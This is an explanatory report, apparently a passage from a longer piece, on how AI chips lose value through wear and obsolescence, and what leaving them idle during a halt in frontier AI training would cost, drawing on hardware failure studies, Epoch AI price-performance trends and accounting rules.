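# What idle AI chips cost: depreciation and obsolescence during a halt in frontier AI training

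## What does it mean for an AI chip to lose value?

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that they cost tens of thousands of dollars each. They lose value quickly, mainly because better chips keep arriving. A halt in training more capable AI models might therefore leave expensive hardware unused while its value falls, and the faster the fall, the costlier the halt would seem to be. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what "value" and "loss" mean, and people in the debate use both words in several senses.

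### Chips, models and halts

An AI chip is fast because it has thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel. Most of a model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the speed gain over an ordinary central processor at several orders of magnitude. Companies use the chips for training and inference, and Nvidia's GPUs can do both. Training builds a model by processing large quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model.

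The largest owners of AI chips are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and data center companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. (Carpinelli and colleagues use the term only for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold about 65% of the cloud market, and call Meta a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centers mostly serve its own applications.) Cloud companies rent out much of this capacity by the hour, and a chip's rent is the market price of one hour of its time. In January 2026, several AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did not own large data centers and rented most of the capacity they used. A company that halts training may therefore not own the chips it was using.

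A training halt is a period in which a lab, a joint project or all developers stop training more capable models. What continues during the halt depends on who has stopped. If one lab halts, its rivals keep training and bidding for chips, and chipmakers keep releasing new designs to sell to them. If governments merge frontier development into a single international project and that project halts, nobody overtakes it at the frontier, but ordinary businesses still run finished models and may still buy chips to run them on. If everyone halts, under a treaty for example, demand for chips to train the next model disappears worldwide, which removes some of the reason to develop better chips.

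None of these halts stops inference by definition, so a chip counts as idle here only if it does no useful work, whether it is switched on or off. A chip that moves from training to answering users' questions is not idle.

### One chip, two causes of loss and two ways of measuring it

The example here is a $40,000 chip, taken from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* by the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026). The chip loses value because of wear and obsolescence. Book depreciation and economic depreciation are ways to measure that loss.

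Wear is the value a chip loses because use damages it or shortens its working life. After two years of use, a chip normally runs as fast as it did when new, so most of the loss from wear comes from the chance that it fails. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that one research cluster replaced its H100s, a widely sold Nvidia model, at a rate of 0.82% a year. At that rate, the expected loss from outright failure in the first year is about $330 on a $40,000 chip. Rates could be higher elsewhere, for example in extreme heat, which Carpinelli and colleagues mention as a possible cause of faster wear.

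Obsolescence is the value a chip loses, even if it still works perfectly, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, new hardware that does the work of the $40,000 chip will cost about $26,800 after one year ($40,000 / 1.49) and about $18,000 after two. The 90% range for the growth rate is 36% to 66%, which puts the two-year figure between about $14,500 and $21,600. Even at the slow end of that range, the chip loses many times more value to obsolescence than to the risk of failure.

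Machines were losing value in this way long before computers. In the 1830s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage observed in *On the Duration of Machinery* that machinery for making goods in great demand "seldom actually wears out", because improvements supersede it first. At the time, a new machine was usually expected to pay for itself in five years and be replaced by a better one in ten. One frame for making patent net, bought for £1,200, sold a few years later for £60, though it was still in good repair. During the boom in that trade, makers abandoned unfinished machines because better designs had already overtaken them.

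Book depreciation is the yearly expense a company records for a chip. The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* defines depreciation as the "systematic allocation" of an asset's cost, less what the owner expects to get for it at the end, over its useful life, which is the number of years over which the accounts spread the cost. Suppose a $40,000 chip will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life and the expense is the same every year. With a four-year life, the expense is $10,000 a year and the chip's book value after two years is $20,000. With an eight-year life, the expense is $5,000 a year and the book value after two years is $30,000. Reported profits over those two years are higher with the longer life, although the chip does the same work. Investors now disagree about which useful life is right for the hyperscalers'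 chips.

Economic depreciation is the fall in what a chip is worth over a period. It reflects wear, obsolescence, swings in supply and demand, and the approach of retirement, since a chip with two good years left is worth less than one with four. In a severe shortage, demand can outweigh the other factors, and an old chip can gain value for a while. Economic depreciation plus interest on the money tied up in the chip is called the user cost. Owning the chip is worthwhile only if its rent, after running costs, covers the user cost.

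Accountants do not try to track economic depreciation year by year, so a reader who assumes the accounts do this will be misled. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that new chip designs reduce a GPU's value far more than hardware failure does, and that depreciation schedules cannot capture this risk because it is so hard to predict. Ornn Compute also recommends financial products for managing the risk, so it has a reason to stress how unpredictable the risk is, but its ranking of the two causes agrees with the arithmetic above.

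### Four yardsticks for a chip's worth

Measuring economic depreciation requires deciding how to value the chip, and Rajgopal complains that people in the debate use different measures of value without saying so. He distinguishes four, which the table applies to the $40,000 chip at two years old. The figures for value in use and exit value rest on assumptions invented for illustration: the owner expects the chip to bring in $10,000 next year after running costs, then $8,000, $6,000, $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000 in the years after; future cash is discounted at 10% a year; and a used-chip dealer offers $15,000.

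| Yardstick | What it measures | The chip after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | The purchase price, less book depreciation so far | $20,000 (four-year life) or $30,000 (eight-year life) |
| Value in use | The present value of the cash the owner expects from using the chip | $25,900 |
| Exit value | What a buyer would pay for the chip today | $15,000 |
| Replacement value | What it would cost today to buy the same amount of computing work | $18,000 |

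These figures differ widely, but none is a mistake. Historical cost is useful because auditors can check it against the cash spent. But it also reflects market conditions at the time of purchase, so a chip bought at the peak of a shortage stays on the books at a higher value than an identical one bought a year later.

Value in use should guide an owner's decision about whether to keep a chip running. It falls to zero at the shutdown point, when the chip's rent (or, for a company that uses its own chips, the value of their work) no longer covers the cost of running it. Outsiders cannot observe value in use because it depends on management's forecasts, which Rajgopal thinks tend to be optimistic, and on how income is divided between the chip and the software, data and engineers that earn it together.

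Exit value doesn't depend on management's forecasts, but the market for used AI chips is thin and its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Exit value can also be far below value in use for equipment that suits its owner but few other buyers. Meta uses AI chips to rank advertisements and rents none of them out, so for Meta a resale price is little more than a cross-check on the chips' worth.

Replacement value measures obsolescence most directly. It is the current cost of buying equipment that can do the same work, which can be much lower than the price of the same chip. Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. By the end of 2025, however, Nvidia's newer GB300 gave 2.33 times as much computing performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, so matching one H100's performance with GB300s cost about $11,200. That figure probably overstates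 the H100's loss in value, because it is based on peak speeds from specification sheets, and real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. New chips may also need new buildings, power and cooling, as Rajgopal points out, so an owner cannot always replace H100s with GB300s.

This last difficulty explains why the table can show a value of $25,900 for a two-year-old chip when $18,000 of new chips does the same work. If new chips were available at once and fitted into the old racks, no owner should value an old chip above its replacement value. When chips are scarce or the data center cannot take new ones, an old chip can be worth more to its owner than its performance on paper suggests.

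Accounting rules do not necessarily close the gap between book value and market value. Under US rules, Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down to its market value only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the book value. (The test usually covers groups of assets, not single chips.) The owner in the example expects $33,000 in total from the chip. With an eight-year life, the chip's book value is $30,000, so the owner does not write it down, and it stays in the accounts at twice what the dealer would pay.

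### What does idleness add?

Obsolescence lowers the value of AI chips as new generations come out, whether the chips are used for training, used for answering questions or left idle. The IASB's international accounting standard likewise requires companies to keep depreciating an idle asset, on the grounds that obsolescence and wear and tear reduce its benefits even when it isn't used. But if a company depreciates the asset by units of output, the charge can fall to zero while nothing is being produced.

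Economists have long disagreed about what to call such a loss. Katz (2008), in *Accounting for Obsolescence*, a paper on how the US government measures the nation's capital, traces the dispute to the 1930s and 1940s. Arthur Pigou held that capital stays intact as long as the machine is physically unchanged, so he did not count obsolescence as depreciation. Friedrich Hayek replied that depreciation has little to do with a machine's physical life. If a manufacturer buys a machine to make a fashionable article and expects to scrap it when the fashion passes in a year, he argued, the whole cost is depreciation for that year, even if the machine is still in good condition. John Hicks counted obsolescence as depreciation only if owners expected it. He also held that the value a machine loses while it stands idle is a capital loss, not depreciation.

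The choice of label matters for national income statistics, but it does not make the owner of an idle chip richer or poorer. Suppose two of the $40,000 chips are bought on the same day, and one works for two years while a training halt keeps the other switched off. At the end, hardware that can do the work of either chip costs $18,000, so both owners have lost $22,000 in replacement value, though the idle chip may be in slightly better condition. The $22,000 cannot be the cost of the idleness, since the owner of the working chip lost it too.

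Yet no owner would be indifferent between the two histories. The idle cost is the value forgone when a chip does no useful work for a period, minus the running costs saved, and it is clearly more than zero. We still have to explain how large it is, and why the speed of obsolescence should affect it at all if the chip would have lost the same value while working.

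## How long do AI chips physically last, and does idling preserve them?

The idle chip in the example above may end its two years in slightly better condition than the working one. The difference depends on how fast work wears chips out, and published claims about that vary greatly. At one research cluster, fewer than 1% of chips were replaced each year, but according to a widely repeated quotation, chips under heavy use last three years at most.

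### Interruptions and replacements

Pessimistic estimates often start from the training of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The run used 16,384 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, according to its own breakdown, which Lockwood gives in notes on the reliability of large computers. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov's article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, uses those 220 stops to derive a failure rate of about 9% a year. 220 of 16,384 chips is 1.3% in 54 days, or 9% over a year, but this is the chips' failure rate only if every stop permanently disabled a different chip.

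Most of the stops probably didn't permanently damage a chip. A large training run spreads one job over all its chips, so a single memory error on one GPU can endanger the whole job, as *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) points out. The GPU usually recovers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine on Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Staff let the other jobs on the affected machine finish, then reboot and test the machine. They replace the GPU only if the reset fails. One bad chip can also produce many errors. On Delta, a single GPU accounted for 99% of nearly 39,000 memory errors of one type.

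*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the Delta study, counts replacements directly. It covers 448 A100s (the model before the H100) over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and staff replaced four chips, all because they would not boot. The H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and staff replaced two chips, both for memory faults. The annual replacement rates are 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, and the H100 figure is the one Zeoli reports.

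Six replacements are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely. The 95% intervals run from 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3.0% for the H100s. Conditions on Delta were also fairly gentle. On average, the A100s were busy 51% of the time and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. The count also excludes the testing phase, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff were still removing defective hardware. Chips running at full load in a hot commercial cluster could need replacing more often.

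*Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers far more chips, the 27,756 V100s (the model before the A100) in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer, from January 2020 to May 2022. Only 112 of them, or 0.4%, had double-bit errors, which the memory can detect but cannot correct. Oak Ridge took 11 of the 33 GPUs with more than one such error out of service. The paper gives no total for replacements from all causes, so 11 is a minimum. The monthly number of double-bit errors did not rise as Summit aged from roughly its second year of operation to its fourth.

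Summit's predecessor, Titan, had much more trouble. It held 18,688 GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) reports that Oak Ridge had to carry out three rounds of repairs, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, 2023) uses records of more than 30,000 GPUs, so at least 11,000 must have been replacements. *GPU Lifetimes* covers a little over 100,000 GPU-years of operation, which makes the replacement rate roughly 11% a year, though some of the replaced chips may still have worked.

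*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher rate, setting the depreciation of computing hardware at 30% a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, there would have been about 30,000 failures over 100,000 GPU-years, and Titan would have needed far more replacements than the records suggest. The 2.8-year average may include only the GPUs that failed, leaving out those still working when Oak Ridge shut the machine down.

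### Where the three-year figure comes from

The claim that chips last one to three years goes back to one anonymous person. Shilov's article quotes a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor, who quoted a "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect guessed that under constant high use "the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible because modern chips give off 700 watts or more. The blogger Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the post to October 2024 and thinks the words come from a paid interview arranged by Tegus, a firm that sells investors access to industry insiders. He argues that such interviews reward confident answers, and that an architect who knew Google's actual failure rate would presumably have given it. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have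 Such Short Lifespans*, was still repeating the claim from the same post in August 2026.

Sayers's article also contains some of the evidence against it. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are running at 100% utilization, and analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) make the same point. Goedecke adds that the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia began making A100s in 2020. Goedecke reads Titan's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled position were still working after three years.

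Public supercomputers plan for long lives too. At Jean Zay, a French national machine, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then several more years of lighter duty, according to Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. They spread the emissions from making the chips over ten years. (For Jean Zay's H100s, installed in 2024, those ten years are still a forecast.)

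This evidence doesn't establish a failure rate. Google's remaining old TPUs can be fully busy even if many others have failed, and cloud companies have an accounting incentive to report long lifetimes. But some fleets have worked for five, six or eight years, so three years can't be the maximum lifespan.

Owners usually retire chips that still work. *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, found that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had stopped offering ten-year-old server GPUs, though AWS had not, and that such chips were often still installed and working. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2019) shut down its Titan supercomputer to make room for a new one. Data Center Dynamics reports that the lab ran another supercomputer, Summit, for almost six years and delayed its shutdown by most of a year because staff thought researchers could still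 use it. More often, owners shut down old chips because newer ones do more work per watt, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains.

### How chips age

Heat speeds up much of the slow damage inside a chip and on its circuit board. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and the GPUs near the top, which got warmer air, failed sooner. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that failure times depended on both the cabinet's position in the room and the GPU's position in the cabinet. On Summit, which was water-cooled, Oles and colleagues found that temperature mattered little after accounting for workload.

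Repeated heating and cooling harms chips in a different way, by straining the joints between silicon, metal and circuit board, which expand by different amounts. A contact can eventually fail, and the computer then loses its connection to the GPU. This fault was one of the two that led to replacements on Titan. It happened ten times among Delta's A100s and never among its H100s, which sit in one module with their main processor.

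Operators can track memory wear by counting row substitutions. When a row of memory cells goes bad, an A100 or H100 permanently replaces it with a spare, and NVIDIA's documentation allows up to 512 such substitutions per GPU. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as Delta's A100s but no more spare rows. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of operation, and an A100 about once every 32. In eight cases, H100s could not make the substitution, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spare rows.

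Use seems to age memory. Oles and colleagues found that GPUs on Summit that had drawn more power over their lifetimes were more prone to double-bit errors. Errors also tended to follow large swings in power draw over the previous 15 minutes. A chip left switched on without work should therefore age more slowly, but it still produces errors. Oles and colleagues compared 166 independent errors with about 50,000 randomly chosen moments. The current job had used the GPU in 94 of the errors and about 22,000 of the moments, and had not used it in the other 72 errors and 28,000 moments. By that comparison, unused GPUs had errors at about 60% of the rate of used ones. The figure is rough, because a corrupted cell goes unnoticed until a program reads it, and the damage may date from earlier work.

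### Left on, switched off or stored

Leaving idle chips powered on causes the least trouble. An unused V100 on the Summit supercomputer drew about 50 watts, or 438 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $35 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling. Newer chips probably draw more. The cooling has to keep running, but temperatures stay steady, and staff can test the chips and catch faults as they appear. Some errors will still occur, because the links between GPUs can fail even when no program is running.

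Switching chips off in place saves nearly all the electricity and stops the electrical wear, but the idle cooling system needs maintenance. Standing water corrodes metal and lets bacteria grow, so staff must either keep treating and circulating the water or drain and dry the loops. They must also keep damp out of the room. All four of the A100s that Delta's staff replaced had failed at boot-up, which suggests that some faults would go unnoticed until the chips were restarted after the halt.

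Storage frees the building and its power supply for other equipment, but operators have to take the machines apart and later reassemble them. Cui and colleagues list faulty connectors and careless installation among the causes of errors in the links between GPUs, so a cluster coming out of storage might well need to repeat something like Delta's testing phase. Chips that arrive during a halt and stay in their boxes will not have been through that phase at all.

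Warranties normally run from delivery, whether or not the chip is used. Two years of idleness would use up two years of a three-year warranty, and an owner who found a defect only at restart might have little time left to claim. NVIDIA also accepts returns for memory faults only when set criteria are met, and a boxed chip cannot meet them because nobody is testing its memory.

No one knows how often chips fail after a long idle period. The studies of Delta, Summit and Titan followed machines in service, and none compared chips in use with chips that had spent months switched off or in storage. The ranking of the three options above is therefore engineering judgment. An owner facing a long halt could improve on it cheaply by restarting a sample of chips every few months and counting the failures.

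### How much value idling saves

The $40,000 chip loses about $13,200 to obsolescence in its first year, whether it is working or idle. The table shows how much switching it off for a year could save under different assumptions about wear. These savings are on the high side because they leave out any aging without power and any failure to restart.

| Assumption about a working chip | Value saved by a year switched off | Relative to the $13,200 |
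|---|---|---|
| Fails at the rate of Delta's A100s (0.36% a year) | $150 | 1% |
| Fails at the rate of Delta's H100s (0.82% a year) | $330 | 2.5% |
| Fails at the top of the H100 range (3.0% a year) | $1,200 | 9% |
| Wears out after six years of use | $800 | 6% |
| Wears out after three years of use | $3,500 | 27% |

In the last two rows, a year of idleness adds a year of service at the end of the chip's life. That year is worth what it would then cost to do the same work on newer hardware. At Epoch AI's growth rate, about $3,700 of new chips will match the old one after six years. At 10% interest, using them for a year would cost about $1,600, or about $800 in present value.

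The failure data support a saving of at most 1% to 9%, more likely in the lower half of that range. The saving would reach about a quarter only if the anonymous architect's guess were right. Idling saves less if the chip is left switched on, perhaps 40% as much, assuming failures follow the same pattern as Summit's memory errors. Failures at restart could wipe out the saving. If one chip in a hundred, by then worth $26,800, failed to restart after a year, the average loss would be about $270 per chip, most of what idling saves at the H100 rate.

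## How fast do newer chips make older ones worth less?

The $40,000 chip in the running example loses $13,200 to obsolescence in its first year. That figure depends on g, the yearly growth rate of the computing performance that a dollar buys. Hardware that costs $1 today will cost $1 / (1 + g) a year from now, so the replacement value of an old chip falls by 1 − 1/(1 + g) a year.

| Growth in computing per dollar (g) | Yearly fall in replacement value | Time to lose half |
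|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 12 years |
| 36% | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 49% | 33% | 1.7 years |
| 66% | 40% | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 50% | 1 year |

The middle three rows are Epoch AI's estimate of 49% and the ends of its 90% range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49% in November 2026, though the sales data behind it stop at the end of 2025.

### Where the 49% comes from

Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers being processed, so a chip doesn't score higher just for working with shorter numbers. A trend line through the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar rising by 49% a year. Without adjusting for inflation, the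 rate is 45%, so replacement value falls by 31% a year.

Price-performance improved unevenly. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. An old chip can therefore hold its replacement value for a year or more and lose half of it in the next. The average rate is a poor guide for a halt of six or twelve months unless we also know whether a new generation arrives during the halt.

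Performance per dollar also improved by an average of 49% a year over a longer period. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia launched nine years earlier, in 2016.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's data center chips, from the mid-2000s to 2025. It found that performance with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together, these trends imply that performance per dollar grew roughly 41% a year, so replacement value fell about 29% a year. The paper warns against comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed, because that nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

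Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it doubled only about every 3.3 years, and that bandwidth per dollar grew just 7% or 8% a year. Bandwidth often limits the speed of inference, so a chip that answers users' questions could become obsolete more slowly than comparisons of peak arithmetic speed suggest. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

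The 49% figure has other limits. Epoch AI includes only the price of the chips, not servers or networking. It gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole sales run, so it misses later discounts. It also counts chips when they are sold, which may be months before they are used.

### An H100 against a GB300

At the end of 2025, it took about $11,200 of GB300s to match the rated performance of one H100. How quickly an H100 lost value by this measure depended on when its owner bought it. One bought for $30,000 in early 2023 lost 63% of its replacement value in a little under three years, or about 30% a year. One bought for $28,000 at the end of 2024 lost 60% in a single year.

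The loss also depends on what the owner can buy instead. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Replacement chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Cost of matching one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| New H100 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $14,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $11,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $4,400 |

The last two rows look cheap partly because Amazon and Google design these chips themselves and pay only their manufacturing partners, while everyone else pays Nvidia's margin. Google could replace an H100's arithmetic for $4,400, but a company that has to buy from Nvidia could not. The 49% trend is an average across all these buyers, weighted toward Nvidia's customers because they spend the most.

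### Performance per watt and the next generation

Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) similarly found that efficiency doubles every two years. At 40% a year, a new chip does 3.8 times as much work per watt as one released four years earlier.

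Nvidia has recently released a new product about once a year. Large sales of the GB200 began in late 2024 and of the GB300 in mid-2025. According to Nvidia, the next generation, Vera Rubin, was already running at several cloud companies in July 2026. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

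The schedule after that is less certain. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that the larger rack meant for the next version of Rubin has been delayed, according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling) reports that Nvidia has dropped a version with four computing dies because of problems assembling it. Nvidia said in November that its roadmap was on track. Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. If that means higher prices, performance per dollar will grow more slowly than performance.

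Early tests of Rubin give some idea of whether the trend is continuing. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compare results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own measurements of Blackwell. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates) per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second for each user, and about four times as many at 200.

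Rubin also costs more to own, at $3.57 an hour per GPU, including power and the building, compared with $1.84 for the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues still put its cost per token at about two-thirds of the GB200's at lower speeds and one-third at 200 tokens a second. Over the roughly two years between the two chips, this means the value of the GB200's work fell by 18% a year at lower speeds and 42% a year at 200 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figure of 33% is between the two. The tests used a pre-production machine, an old model and short exchanges, so the 18% and 42% figures could change.

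Some published multiples are much larger. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin produces 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding tasks done by AI agents. Ratios like this can grow sharply when the older chip is near the limit of what it can do. In the CoreWeave comparison, Rubin's lead rises to 5.4 times at 300 tokens a second, a speed at which the GB300 barely works. A GB300 doing slower work has lost much less of its value.

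### When does an old chip stop paying?

A chip can lose most of its replacement value and still be worth running, because its owner has already paid for it. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on the economics of inference, splits a GPU's hourly cost into depreciation, electricity and maintenance. Depreciation drops out of the decision to keep the chip running, since switching it off does not bring the purchase price back. If we ignore resale and add the cost of hosting, the shutdown point is the rent at which

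rent = power draw × PUE × electricity price + maintenance + hosting.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Hosting counts only if removing the chip saves the owner money, for example by letting them give up rented space.

In this example, an H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, in a data center with a PUE of 1.3. Annual maintenance costs 3% of the $30,000 purchase price, the rate in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and hosting is assumed to cost $150 per kilowatt per month.

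| Electricity price per kWh | Shutdown rent per hour, hosting already committed | Shutdown rent per hour, hosting avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $0.24 | $0.51 |
| $0.14 | $0.34 | $0.61 |
| $0.21 | $0.46 | $0.72 |

The two higher electricity prices come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which estimates power costs at AI data centers of different sizes. It also assumes a GPU rent of $2.40 an hour, about four times the $0.61 in the table. If an H100's rent started at $2.40 and fell by 33% a year, it would reach $0.61 after 3.4 years and $0.34 after 4.9. The oldest H100s would by then be seven or eight years old, about as old as the TPUs that Google still keeps busy. At the same rate of decline, if electricity rose from 8 to 21 cents, an owner who can avoid the hosting cost would shut the chip down about 11 months sooner, and one who has already committed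 to that cost would do so about 20 months sooner.

A site that is short of power may retire its chips well before this. Suppose it has one megawatt for computers, enough for about 770 H100s, and the rent of an H100 has fallen to $1.00 an hour. The H100s bring in $770 an hour and cost $260 to run (at $0.34 each), leaving $510. New chips that do 3.8 times as much work per watt would bring in about $2,930 an hour from the same megawatt. Suppose they cost $35 million to buy and the same $260 an hour to run. Their user cost, at 10% interest and 33% economic depreciation, is about $1,700 an hour. That leaves $970 an hour, more than the $510 from the H100s, so the owner should replace the H100s even though they earn almost three times their running costs.

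An owner with spare power could install the new chips and keep the old ones. The swap also stops making sense if the price of computing falls far enough. In this example, once the rent of an H100 drops below about $0.79, the revenue from the extra computing no longer covers the cost of the new hardware, and the owner should keep the H100s until their rent falls to $0.34. Sites short of power therefore retire old chips earliest when demand for computing is strong.

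*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a formula for how far a site with fixed power falls behind if it keeps its chips. Let λ be the rate of permanent failures and h the growth rate of performance per watt, both as continuous rates. Over T years, the site's average output, relative to one that always has the newest chips, is

(1 − e^(−(λ + h)T)) / ((λ + h)T).

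If H100s are replaced at the rate seen in the Delta cluster and performance per watt grows 40% a year, the average over four years is 54%. If only failures are counted, it is 98%.

### Does falling behind a rival make chips lose value faster?

So far, the speed of obsolescence has not depended on who owns the chip. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, propose a model in which the owner's position matters a great deal:

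depreciation rate = wear + a × frontier growth + b × gap to the leader.

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the firm's own, so it is zero for the leader. The multiplier a equals 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of competing firms and θ measures how strongly customers prefer a more capable product. When N and θ are large, even a leader loses value quickly if it stops improving.

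Zhang and Zhang set wear at 8% a year, frontier growth at 10%, N at 4, θ at 2.5 and b at 0.6. With these values, a leader that stopped improving would lose about 37% a year. They report a baseline of about 23%, which does not follow from these parameters. A firm 10% behind the leader would lose about 6 percentage points more than the leader. In their simulation, when one firm raises its research spending by half, its rivals' depreciation rises above 40% a year.

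These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers choose one supplier at a time, that they can switch freely, and that the frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Because of the last assumption, the model cannot show what would happen if everyone stopped. The formula is also an approximation for firms of nearly equal capability, so it is least reliable for firms far behind.

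More importantly, the asset in this model is an AI model's capability, not a chip. If a lab stops training and its rivals carry on, customers may leave its chatbot, but its H100s can still earn the same market rent as the leader's. The lab can rent its chips out, or stop renting them if it never owned them. A lab that halts alone does lose value by falling behind the leader, but that loss shouldn't be added to the 33% that the chips lose. The exception is an owner that can use its chips only for its own products, because the chips become less valuable to it if those products lose customers.

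### Scarcity and better software

The replacement value formula assumes that the owner can buy new chips today. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, limited production in 2025. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour and costs $0.34 an hour to run earns about $18,000 a year if it is always busy. That is more than the $11,200 price of enough GB300 capacity to match it on paper. Either computing is scarce or the GB300's real advantage is smaller than its specifications suggest, and probably both are true. An owner who has to wait a year for new chips should value an old one at no less than what it will earn in the meantime.

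Software can also make an old chip more productive. Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB200's performance in 2025 and in July 2026. The difference implies that a year of software work raised the GB200's output by roughly 40% at low speeds and by about two-thirds at 200 tokens a second. These gains are comparable to a year of hardware progress, but they preserve the old chip's value only to the extent that new chips gain less from software. Rubin may well gain more, because its software is still at an early stage.

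How fast an older chip loses value depends heavily on whether it can share kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a GPU, with newer chips. Kernels for the H100 don't run on Blackwell, so programmers had to write new ones, and H100 owners got little from that work. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, which gives programmers a reason to keep improving them. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to need many new kernels, which would weaken that reason.

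Chips that data centers have thrown out can still be useful. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes software that runs a language model with 70 billion parameters on retired V100s, which cost about $60 each second-hand. But a V100 drawing 300 watts around the clock uses about $480 of electricity a year, including cooling, at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running one therefore pays only where power is cheap or computing is scarce.

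## What have rents and resale prices shown?

Rents and resale prices, unlike replacement value, reflect what people will pay for an old chip, including during shortages and gluts. The H100's rent fell for more than two years from 2023, then rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Resale prices have fallen at very different rates, in some cases much faster than rents.

### The H100's rent

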